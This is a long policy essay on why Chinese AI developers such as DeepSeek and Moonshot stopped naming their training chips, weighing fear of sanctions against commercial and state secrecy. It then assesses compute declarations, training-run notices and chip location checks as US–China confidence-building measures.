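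If the make of a data centre's chips were a state secret, local officials should not have left it in these public records. They evidently saw no problem with doing so, at least in late 2024, even though the records showed that Chinese companies planned to get around US export controls.

The approvals are weak evidence of China's actual compute stock. An approval shows only what a company told officials it would build. Companies had an incentive to name the best chips they could think of, and local officials had an incentive to approve impressive projects. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing services. A won tender is better evidence than an approval because a customer is waiting for the service, but it doesn't prove that any chips arrived. The Asia Business Daily headline *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to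 Build Data Centers* goes well beyond Bloomberg's finding that the companies wanted the chips.

The Decoder notes that the documents do not show how the companies planned to get the chips. At around $30,000 each, 115,000 H100s would cost about $3.5 billion, and black-market prices could be higher. US officials doubted that China could obtain so many banned chips, and Nvidia said smuggled products were no basis for a large data centre. Both had reasons to play down the plans, since success on this scale would have meant the export controls had failed badly.

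The approvals also contain little information about who would use the computing power. An employee of one investor told Bloomberg that DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies had shown interest in its project, according to Asia Business Daily. This is a sales claim from someone looking for customers, and it does not show that any of those companies signed a contract.

Tenders also give an incomplete picture of who is buying chips. State bodies usually have to publish theirs, but private companies like ByteDance can order servers without telling the public. Purchases that involve state secrets follow separate secrecy rules, so military tenders are mostly missing too. The public record is therefore most complete for ordinary state projects. In November 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly required these projects to use only domestic chips, so more recent tenders are likely to name fewer Nvidia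 chips, whatever private companies are buying.

### Access from abroad

Foreigners have been losing access to Chinese records for several years. In 2023 news organisations reported that Wind, a financial data company in Shanghai, had stopped providing some company records to overseas users, and that CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, had suspended parts of its service to foreign universities. The damaged web pages that led Pilz and colleagues to withhold their search method may be part of the same trend.

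The restrictions of 2023 were incomplete, since Bloomberg could still find the Xinjiang documents two years later. None of these examples shows that officials removed or blocked those documents after the article appeared. A page can disappear because a local government redesigned its website or a project failed. Better evidence would be an archived copy of a tender that is no longer available, or a portal that opens in China but not from abroad. Even then, the reason might be a general policy on foreign access to data, one that has little to do with AI chips.

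## Sanctions exposure, commercial secrecy and state secrecy compared

Chinese secrecy law gives officials at state data centres a clear reason to keep their chip inventories private, but it gives private labs only a vague one. The labs may also stay quiet because they fear US sanctions, want to protect business information as American companies do, or want to avoid trouble with Chinese officials over foreign chips.

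A developer can have all of these motives at once, but they predict differences in which facts it leaves out, which chips it avoids mentioning and when it stops mentioning them.

### What each explanation predicts

A developer that mainly fears sanctions is likely to be open about chips it could get lawfully and silent about restricted ones. It would probably stop naming its hardware when it switches to restricted chips, rather than when, for example, it starts charging more for its models. It can disclose training compute more freely, because that figure doesn't identify the chips.

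If the motive is commercial, Chinese developers would probably disclose about as much as American competitors with similar products. They would still publish figures that help to sell a model, as the low GPU-hours for DeepSeek's V3 did.

If state secrecy explains the silence, the silence should cover systems that the state owns or that are used for state work, whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei. A private start-up should then be freer to talk about its computing power than a state-owned phone company.

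If developers fear China's own purchase restrictions, they should stay quiet about foreign chips and publicize Chinese ones. They should also have said less about foreign chips since 2025, when officials began to push harder for domestic hardware. Fear of US sanctions would also explain silence about smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The two explanations differ over Nvidia chips that the US allows, which a developer could disclose without risking sanctions but might not want to publicize in China.

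### How the cases fit

In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts what happened, "no" means it predicts something else, and a dash means it makes no prediction. The ratings are judgements, and some are close.

| Case | Sanctions | Commercial secrecy | State secrecy | Chinese purchase restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale machines with Chinese processors stay off the TOP500 | partly | no | partly | no |
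| DeepSeek names the H800 for V3 but no training chip for V4 | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Moonshot names the H800 for K2 and K2.5 but no training chip when it launches K3 | yes | partly | no | partly |
| ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster becomes public through a leak | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Meituan advertises its number of chips but not their maker | partly | partly | no | no |
| China Telecom names its 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | partly | yes | no | yes |
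| Officials publish national totals without owners or chip makers | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Local officials in Xinjiang publish plans that name restricted Nvidia chips | no | – | no | – |

State secrecy explains the cases poorly outside supercomputing. If the explanation held, China Telecom and the Xinjiang governments are the sort of organisations that should have stayed silent, yet they named their chips or let companies name them in their plans. But the table is biased against this explanation, because outsiders would probably never hear of the systems that secrecy rules protect best, such as military clusters, and so couldn't include them as cases.

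The Xinjiang plans are the clearest evidence against the sanctions explanation. But they may only show that local officials did not expect American readers, since the companies gave the chip names to the office responsible for approval, and that office published them.

Adding up the "yes" ratings would be misleading, because the cases differ in quality and several are not independent. DeepSeek and Moonshot provide the best evidence, since each can be compared before and after it changed hardware.

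### Two labs that stopped naming their chips

The table below uses the rule of thumb for training compute from the first section.

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Training chip the developer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | H800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | none |
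| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | H800 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | not in the model card | not calculated | none at launch |

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), names no training chip and gives no cluster size or GPU-hours in its chapters on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training. The report is detailed in most other respects. It includes the learning rates, the batch sizes and two tricks that kept training from becoming unstable, one of which slowed the run by about 20% while it was switched on. DeepSeek even admits that it doesn't fully understand why the tricks work.

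DeepSeek writes that it validated one component, which overlaps calculation with communication between chips, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend processors. The component made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. This shows that the company has used both kinds of chip, but not which it used to train V4.

There is also a weak technical hint that DeepSeek used Blackwell chips. DeepSeek describes doing part of the model's attention calculation entirely in FP4, a 4-bit number format. Blackwell chips have circuits for FP4 arithmetic and Hopper chips don't, but Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports FP4, and software can imitate the format on older chips. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4* (2026), published when the model came out, assumed that DeepSeek was still limited to Hoppers.

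DeepSeek's separate model card also omits training hardware and training compute, although it has an entry for the hardware users need (DeepSeek, 2026). The card's headings closely resemble those in the EU's documentation form for general-purpose AI models, where training compute is meant for regulators, not the public. The form may therefore explain the omissions in the card, but not those in the technical report.

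DeepSeek thus stopped publishing the information outsiders need to identify its chips, though it still published enough for them to calculate training compute. At 35% utilisation, V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 7.8 million GPU-hours on H800s or 3.1 million on GB200s. Finishing in two to three months would require 3,600 to 5,400 H800s or 1,400 to 2,100 GB200s. The GB200 range is a little below the best estimate from Unemployment Labs, but DeepSeek's figures don't show which range is right.

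Moonshot's change is less clear-cut. According to InfoQ (2025), the company trained K2 on H800s in machines with eight GPUs each. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the number of active parameters and training tokens. Moonshot named the H800 again for K2.5. In Kimi (2026), the post that launched K3 in mid-July 2026, Moonshot named no training chip but promised more detail in a later technical report.

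Moonshot also disclosed less about K3's training data. NVIDIA, citing Moonshot's model card, lists the amount of text as undisclosed. The number of training tokens has little to do with export controls, so commercial secrecy better explains that omission.

Moonshot named Nvidia chips that it used for testing. Its launch post says that it tested K3's programming skills on an H200, on an L20 (a smaller chip that Nvidia made for China) and on a processor from an unnamed "alternative vendor". The model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, says that it ran another test on H20s instead of the usual H100s. Moonshot was therefore probably not afraid to mention Nvidia in front of Chinese officials, although a few test machines are less embarrassing than the cluster that trained its flagship model. Naming the H200 is also slightly awkward because Nvidia had reportedly delivered none to approved Chinese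 buyers by May, though Moonshot could have rented one abroad.

### What the change suggests

Both companies stopped their disclosures at the model generation whose weights match Blackwell. Fear of sanctions predicts this timing better than commercial or state secrecy does.

DeepSeek also did not say in April that it had used H800s again, which, if true, would have been an easy answer to the American allegation about Blackwells. Some companies never answer accusations, but DeepSeek had volunteered that it used H800s for V3 16 months earlier, when it was under much less suspicion. Moonshot's silence in its launch post was not a reaction to the White House's accusation over GB300s, which came a few days later.

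MiniMax said in June 2025 that it had used 512 H800s for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model. Unemployment Labs lists no chip disclosure for MiniMax-M2.7, released in April 2026, although that model still matches Hopper. MiniMax seems to have become quieter before its models showed any sign of Blackwell, so a switch to Blackwell can't be the whole reason it disclosed less. Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash also matches Hopper and has no disclosure listed.

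One possible explanation for this is that MiniMax switched to a restricted chip of the same generation, since the Hopper fingerprint is the same for the H100, H200 and H800. It may also have been reacting to Chinese pressure against foreign hardware, or it may have stopped caring about the detail. Moonshot, however, still named the H800 for K2.5 in January 2026, after Chinese authorities had reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Any official disapproval had therefore not stopped all private labs from naming foreign chips by then.

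ChinaTalk argues that people expected DeepSeek, more than any other lab, to show that Chinese chips could train a leading model. It cites the Chinese technology news site 36Kr, whose sources linked V4's late release partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend chips, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. If DeepSeek had named a Blackwell in the V4 report, it would have admitted to Chinese officials that the move had not worked, and to American officials that it had a restricted chip.

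When DeepSeek announced V4, it said that a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting its V4-Pro service and that prices should fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in 2026. Fear of Chinese officials predicts this disclosure rather well, but commercial secrecy doesn't, because competitors would want to know that a rival can't serve all its customers.

### Fundraising as another explanation

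Both companies were also raising large sums, which might have changed what they wanted to publish. DeepSeek opened to outside investors in mid-April 2026, according to 36Kr's sources, about a week before it released V4. It needed money for larger models and for keeping its staff.

A company seeking investors may prefer to discuss its chips privately. The host of DeepSeek's leaked meeting apparently did, and asked the audience not to pass on the number of cards. DeepSeek also had a particular reason not to publish another low training cost. After the reaction to V3's $5.6 million, it would have been awkward for a company asking investors to pay for more chips. Pre-training V4-Pro on H800s would have cost about $16 million at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek used for V3.

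This could explain why the GPU-hours disappeared, but it explains the missing chip name much less well. DeepSeek could have named the H800 without giving any cost, and investors would have learned nothing new. Moonshot had reportedly closed a $500 million funding round only weeks before it released K2.5, yet it still named the H800 for that model, a chip that Chinese companies could once buy lawfully.

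Fundraising might still affect disclosure if the chips were restricted. Investors dislike the risk that a company will be put on the Entity List, so a founder would have more reason than usual to keep such chips out of a public document. But the company's underlying concern would then be sanctions, and the possible loss of investment would only add to it.

### How much other developers disclose

Developers everywhere often don't disclose their hardware. In a June 2026 audit, Hugging Face found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 popular models (41%) and no sign of any chip for at least 40%.

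The audit probably overstates how many developers disclosed their hardware. Its software counted terms such as "CUDA", Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence of disclosure, but a developer may mention CUDA only because the finished model runs on it. The sample also includes many small models whose makers may never have considered disclosing their hardware, so it is weak evidence of what leading labs choose to withhold.

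Closed models are harder to assess. Hugging Face cites Epoch AI's database of notable models, which lists training hardware for 38% of the closed ones. Epoch also uses sources other than developers' own reports, so the share of developers that reported their hardware is lower.

Reports and announcements link both OpenAI and Anthropic to Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, but according to Hugging Face, neither company says which hardware trained which model or how it divides work among suppliers. Both also keep their flagship models' parameter and training token counts private, so outsiders can't calculate training compute as they can for V4.

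The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, compared with 46 for Anthropic, 35 for OpenAI, 31 for Meta and 14 for xAI. These scores make it hard to argue that Chinese developers are unusually secretive overall, but they cover many subjects and so don't rank the companies on compute. Training compute was among the subjects that companies generally disclosed least about.

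Leading American and Chinese labs tend to withhold different facts about their compute. American labs often announce how many chips they will have. Anthropic, for example, said in October 2025 that a deal with Google would give it access to up to one million TPUs. DeepSeek publishes enough information to calculate a model's training compute, but no chip inventory. This difference suggests that commercial secrecy isn't the only motive, since it should lead both to hide roughly the same facts. An American lab that announces a huge purchase impresses investors and customers, while a Chinese lab that did the same would have to explain where the chips came from.

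Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI's closed models also slightly understates the case for the sanctions explanation, because a company that publishes its weights has already disclosed much more. American developers have often named the chips behind their open-weight models. Meta reported the H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1, and OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The gap in DeepSeek's V4 report looks odd by comparison.

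Chinese labs also built their reputations partly on openness. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, note that researchers at these labs see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. They also describe a shift towards more permissive licences. DeepSeek followed this trend. It at first restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, but released V4 under the very permissive MIT licence. DeepSeek was giving users more freedom with its models while disclosing less about its hardware, which does not fit a general retreat into commercial secrecy.

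### What companies tell the stock exchange

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, so both had to publish audited accounts and describe their main risks. These documents are good evidence of what a Chinese AI developer reveals when it can't stay silent.

According to Chinese press coverage of Zhipu's prospectus, the company paid about 1.55 billion yuan ($215 million) for computing services in 2024, or about 70% of its research and development spending. That would rent about 12,000 H800s running all year at $2 per GPU-hour, or twice as many at $1. The same money could also have rented Ascend chips or a mixture, so the figure is a poor guide to Zhipu's hardware. MiniMax also reported computing as an expense.

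Accounting rules partly explain why company filings contain so little about chips. A company that buys servers has to record them as assets, but usually includes them in a single total for equipment. If it rents them, investors may see only a service fee. Hong Kong's listing rules require applicants to disclose material costs and risks, but do not specifically require them to list processors by make.

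The accounts also slightly weaken the commercial explanation. Annual spending on computing is probably more useful to a competitor than the name of a chip, because it shows how aggressively the company is investing and how long its money will last. Zhipu has had to publish that figure. A listed company that still withholds chip names protects fairly little from its competitors, but it may protect its suppliers from US officials.

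### How far the motives can be separated

No executive of a Chinese AI company appears to have explained publicly why the company doesn't disclose its chips. The most direct testimony comes from supercomputing, where an unnamed scientist blamed trade friction with the United States, and Dongarra's Chinese colleagues told him they were not permitted to submit results. Those remarks concern state institutions, and a private lab's reasons could be quite different. In his alleged comment about "noncompliant chips", Liang did not say why DeepSeek published less.

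Without such statements, the motives are easiest to separate by type of information. Fear of sanctions best explains why DeepSeek and Moonshot don't name the chips behind their newest models, and commercial secrecy explains very little of that. Commercial motives are at least as plausible as fear of sanctions for the missing GPU-hours and token counts. Official orders seem to explain most of the silence about state supercomputers, though the officials who gave them may also have been worried about sanctions.

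Fear of Washington and fear of Beijing are much harder to tell apart. A lab with Blackwells in China, for example, has good reasons to hide them from both governments. Meituan's vague wording about its chips suggests fear of Washington, since Chinese officials would presumably have been glad to see a domestic chipmaker named. MiniMax's silence about a Hopper model is weak evidence of fear of Beijing.

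A model trained on licensed H200s would be a better test, because Washington approved some sales of these chips while Chinese officials discouraged them. Several large internet companies reportedly received about 10,000 each, enough to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about a month. If one of them names the H200 in its next technical report, fear of Washington was probably the main reason for the earlier silence. If it doesn't, commercial secrecy and fear of Chinese officials become more likely explanations.

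## Declaring compute as a confidence-building measure

Some researchers argue that the United States and China would both be safer if each knew more about the other's AI computing power. Governments could declare it as a confidence-building measure, a usually voluntary step that rival states take to make misreading each other less likely. But Chinese developers who won't name their chips in a technical report have even less reason to name them to a foreign government.

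### Advance notice of military exercises

European states tried something similar during the Cold War. NATO and the Warsaw Pact both held exercises large enough to be the opening move of an invasion, and governments worried that they would mistake one for the other. In *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) agreed to give each other at least 21 days' notice of any exercise involving 25,000 or more troops, according to the OSCE, which later replaced the conference.

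The arrangement was voluntary, and states could choose whether to invite observers. The superpowers did not really want these measures, according to the Stimson Center (1998). Neutral and non-aligned countries insisted on them, partly because they resented being excluded from separate arms talks between the two alliances. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops would take part. The Reagan administration later called this a violation.

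CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) made the rules much stricter.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days; one year above 40,000 troops and two years above 75,000 |
| Annual calendar of exercises | No | Yes |
| Observers | Optional | Required at larger exercises |
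| Inspections on demand | None | Up to three a year in any one country |

The Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory only in the last weeks of the Stockholm talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators then spent many hours on procedures to ensure that inspection teams could go where they wanted and see what they wanted. It had taken 11 years to get from voluntary notice to notice that others could check. It is hard to say how much the measures did for peace, because Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time.

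Both agreements covered what armies were doing, not how many soldiers and tanks they had. European states exchanged detailed inventories of their forces only from 1990, when the Cold War was ending. For AI, the closest thing to the Helsinki measures would be advance notice of a large training run. Declaring a country's compute stock is more like handing over a list of tanks, and probably requires more trust.

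### From hotlines to chip registries

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held on such measures for large AI models. Participants suggested crisis hotlines, sharing information about accidents, documents describing what a model can do, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises, and shared safety tests. None of these is a declaration of compute. Shoker and colleagues note that states dislike agreements that require much openness about their capabilities, and see more hope in safety research, which a lab can share without helping a rival build a better model.

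*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on chips. It argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical, countable and made by very few companies. Cloud providers and developers could report large training runs to a regulator, and chip makers and sellers could record every transfer in an international registry. The paper also discusses monitoring what chips are doing without exposing users' private data. Sastry, Heim and their colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these ideas would be desirable.

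*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check that nobody has trained a model in breach of an agreed rule. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced those weights. Governments would also have to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The design aims to keep the developer's models, data and settings confidential.

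Later research has examined cheating by states more closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. In the paper's scheme, states declare most of their existing chips when they join, and inspectors then monitor those chips and track new ones as they leave the factory. The paper concludes that finding undeclared chips is the hardest part, and that the proposals don't address it enough.

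The more ambitious proposals depend on technology that is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model among the tools that do not yet meet the standard governments would need. Much of the appeal of a declaration is that it needs no new technology.

### Do rivals overestimate what they can't see?

The usual argument for declaring compute is that secrecy leads rivals to overestimate it. If so, a declaration would narrow the range of plausible figures, and planners would spend less preparing for the worst.

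Sastry and colleagues give the "missile gap" as an example. In the late 1950s, mistaken estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few. Large investments in compute could lead to a similar mistake if outsiders don't know what they are for.

But governments also underestimate what they can't see. International inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Estimates of China's AI hardware may have erred in both directions. Alexandr Wang's figure of 50,000 H100s for DeepSeek was probably too high, while the head of BIS put Huawei's maximum output for 2025 well below what Bloomberg's sources reported.

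A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A government that can't see a rival's data centres can't rule out that the rival has a very large amount of computing power, even if its best guess is too low. Cautious planners may prepare for that possibility.

### A declaration that nobody can check

Suppose American analysts think that China has between 1.5 million and 4 million H100-equivalents, and China declares 2.5 million. If the analysts suspect that China is hiding chips, they will raise their lower figure to 2.5 million but leave the upper one, their worst case, at 4 million. To bring the upper figure down, they need a way to rule out large undeclared data centres. If they could be sure of detecting any hidden compute that exceeded 10% of the declared total, the range would shrink to between 2.5 million and 2.75 million.

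Satellites can partly verify a declaration of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents in smaller sites would take at least 150 of them, which would be hard to keep secret. China could also put undeclared AI chips in known data centres, where satellites can't distinguish them from ordinary servers.

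Satellites are much less useful for a single training run. Will DePue's best estimate, based on Kimi K3's weight fingerprint, is that the model was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 GB200s or GB300s, equivalent to 5,000 to 7,500 H100s. A data centre with only those chips would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

Sales records are another check, but they work poorly for China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The official Chinese total for July 2026 was equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s. The two figures may not conflict, because their dates and definitions differ, but an analyst comparing them could not tell whether officials had inflated the total or Epoch had missed half the chips.

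Both sides also know that a government may have reasons to lie. Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may exaggerate or under-report what their AI models can do. A country that is behind may want to appear to have plenty of chips already, so that export controls look pointless, or to appear weak, so that its rival sees no need for more controls. American officials would probably suspect China of exaggerating if it declared a high number and of under-reporting if it declared a low one.

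### Would better figures slow the race?

Declaring compute might not build confidence, even if the figure is accurate and everyone believes it. Sastry and colleagues expect compute transparency to ease competition in general, but they cite research suggesting that it could sometimes intensify the race. For example, a government that learns its rival is just behind may speed up.

Export controls make the effect of a declaration still harder to predict. American officials could argue from a high Chinese total that the controls were leaking and should be tightened, or from a low one that they were working and should continue. Chinese negotiators would have to expect one of these responses to any number they gave.

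Compute is also only part of what planners worry about, and a declaration can narrow their estimates of a developer's chips while leaving them almost as uncertain about its capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training compute, so an American official who had known DeepSeek's exact chip count in 2024 might still have underestimated its model.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

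*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons because monitoring has to show each side that the other is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. For many weapons, no such level of monitoring exists, so states keep arming even though both would save money by stopping. The Belfer Center's notice for Vaynman's seminar, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information one side collects to check an agreement can also reveal the other's targets and unrelated capabilities.

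A list of AI chips would be especially revealing because it would need to include models, quantities and addresses to be verifiable. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could use those details to find smugglers and decide which data centres to sanction. Hackers or military planners could use the addresses too. The addresses would stay sensitive for years because data centres stay in place, whereas notice of a troop exercise becomes harmless once the troops have gone home.

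*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain why arms control is difficult for AI. The harder it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, the more closely inspectors have to look. The same chips can run a chatbot or a weapons laboratory's software, so arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that an agreement limited to superintelligence is more promising and could work even with imperfect monitoring.

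In nuclear negotiations, states tried to protect commercial as well as state secrets, and worried most about monitoring of the parts of the supply chain in which they led, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). American negotiators might therefore be most protective of training methods. For China, openness about chips would instead expose an area where it is behind and depends on its rival. Shoker and colleagues report that some researchers have said the Chinese military sees transparency as a disadvantage, and the military may be right about chips.

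### Who would learn what

The designs differ in how much they reveal and to whom. The table compares them from the point of view of a Chinese company with restricted chips.

| Design | What it reveals | Who learns it | Does it expose restricted chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | Combined speed of a country's AI chips | Everyone | Not at any one company |
| Notice of large training runs | The developer, the date and the rough amount of compute | The other government | Only if the notice names the chips |
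| Confidential filing | Potentially everything | A third party | Yes, but only to the third party |
| Immunity for past purchases | The chips and how the owner got them | The government that grants immunity | Yes, on purpose |
| Proofs that hide the underlying data | Whether a training run obeyed a rule | Inspectors | Possibly |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where each chip is | The chip maker or export authority | Yes, if a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be |

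**Notice of large training runs** depends heavily on the threshold for what counts as large. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in a former US rule, China would not have had to declare either DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Meituan's LongCat-2.0, since each took about a tenth of that. At 10²⁵ FLOP, LongCat-2.0 would have been just above the threshold and V4-Pro's pre-training just below it, but the developers' figures are not precise enough to settle such close cases.

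**Confidential filing** would let companies report details of their compute to a body that published only a summary. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles confidential nuclear declarations in roughly this way, but AI has no equivalent that both Washington and Beijing trust. Sastry and colleagues warn that a collection of such reports would be a uniquely attractive target for spies. Chinese officials would probably be reluctant to allow these filings because China's secrecy rules can treat combined data as more sensitive than its parts.

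**Immunity for past purchases** addresses the confession problem most directly. Koopmanschap and Barten do not include it among the policy categories they list from the eight proposals. The BIS guidance of May 2026 is a partial precedent, since it let data centres keep using chips they might hold without a licence. Full immunity would need promises from both the Justice Department and the Commerce Department. Those promises would also have to cover suppliers, because a company that explains how it got its chips also reveals who sold them.

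Companies might keep buying smuggled chips if they expected another amnesty, so immunity would need a firm cut-off date. Immunity also wouldn't protect companies from Chinese officials who disapprove of foreign chips.

**Proofs that hide the underlying data** may still reveal information about a developer's hardware. One way to check a developer's account is to repeat part of the work and see whether the results match. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes dozens of tests of this idea on finished models. When the settings stayed the same, the results were almost always identical, bit for bit, but an inspector could detect some changes in software or setup only by repeating the work on identical hardware. If the same is true of training, the inspector would need to know which chip the developer used, and many Chinese developers withhold that information.

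*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors can analyse it later. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, which is useful when one uses Nvidia and the other Huawei. But the device is not meant to detect undeclared clusters.

### What a national total would show about one company

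Suppose a Chinese company has 3,000 smuggled B200s in a data centre in China. At the peak speed given earlier, the chips provide

3,000 × 2,250 trillion = 6.75 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 6.75 EFLOPS

China's official total was about 2,450 EFLOPS in July 2026, so the company's share is less than 0.3%. Capacity grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month in the first half of the year, so every two days the country added as much as this company owns. Nobody could identify the company's chips in the total or tell if it had left them out.

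More detailed figures would expose the company quickly. If the government published a total by type of chip, any entry for Blackwell would show that restricted chips had reached China. If it published monthly totals by province, an additional 6.75 EFLOPS would be easy to notice in a province that previously had 50. A list by owner would name the company.

Disclosing the national total could still expose China to accusations of evading export controls. Analysts can subtract the chips that Nvidia sold legally and those that Chinese factories made, and ask where the rest came from. For example, Huawei's reported output explains only part of the growth in the second half of 2025. The rest may include older equipment, but an American official could easily present it as evidence of smuggling.

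The national total also doesn't show the size of the largest cluster that one developer can use, which is what American planners most want to know. The chips belong to many owners in many places, so they can't all work on one training run. If they could, all 2,450 EFLOPS at 35% utilisation would complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than a day and a half. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 11 months for the same run.

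Any declared total goes out of date quickly. China's official figure rose from about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 2,185 a year later, so a declaration made in June 2025 would have shown only 36% of the capacity in June 2026.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this growth affects a more demanding agreement, a pause in frontier AI. In the model, the pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As compute grows, a country that secretly resumes work can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9, though that figure depends on assumed inputs. Compute declarations would also go out of date as compute grows, so they would need frequent updates, probably every few months.

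### Chip location checks and the H20

A location check works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic key that identifies it. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres away.

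A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away, or its owner may have a bad connection or be delaying the signal deliberately. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that an unusually fast line can make a distant chip look closer. This would work if the test assumes ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light. An attacker could also take over one of the servers. The check can't find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, such as one in a warehouse or on a ship.

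Location checks for AI chips are cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing optional location-checking software, reportedly for Blackwell first. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

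Physical checks are stronger but slower and more intrusive. Inspectors could visit data centres, or BIS could ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors can also be fooled. Three men connected with the server maker Super Micro put non-working replicas with serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China, according to their 2026 indictment. One of them allegedly pretended to work for a local law firm during the inspection.

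Chinese officials have reacted badly to the idea of chips that report their location. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Washington had cleared for sale again a few weeks earlier. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The agency referred to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia for documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency published no technical evidence of one in the H20.

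A location check needs only a chip's identity and the time it takes to reply, so it is not a backdoor. But a Chinese buyer would find it difficult to be sure that an American company's software did nothing else. The wider fear also has some basis, since four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, which could turn chips off.

Beijing may also have had commercial or political reasons for summoning Nvidia. Officials were encouraging companies to buy domestic chips, and a security accusation would help with that whether or not they believed it.

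Avellar and Grunewald hope that tools for enforcing export controls could later monitor international agreements. But the H20 dispute suggests that Chinese officials are likely to see the checks as surveillance, because they show Washington where American chips are and give Beijing nothing comparable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse verification methods. A version that both sides might accept would probably have to use equipment that both Chinese and American engineers had inspected.

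### What the United States and Europe could offer in return

Beijing would presumably want something similar from Washington, but the US government collects less of this information than it once planned to. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no comparable federal requirement appears to have replaced it.

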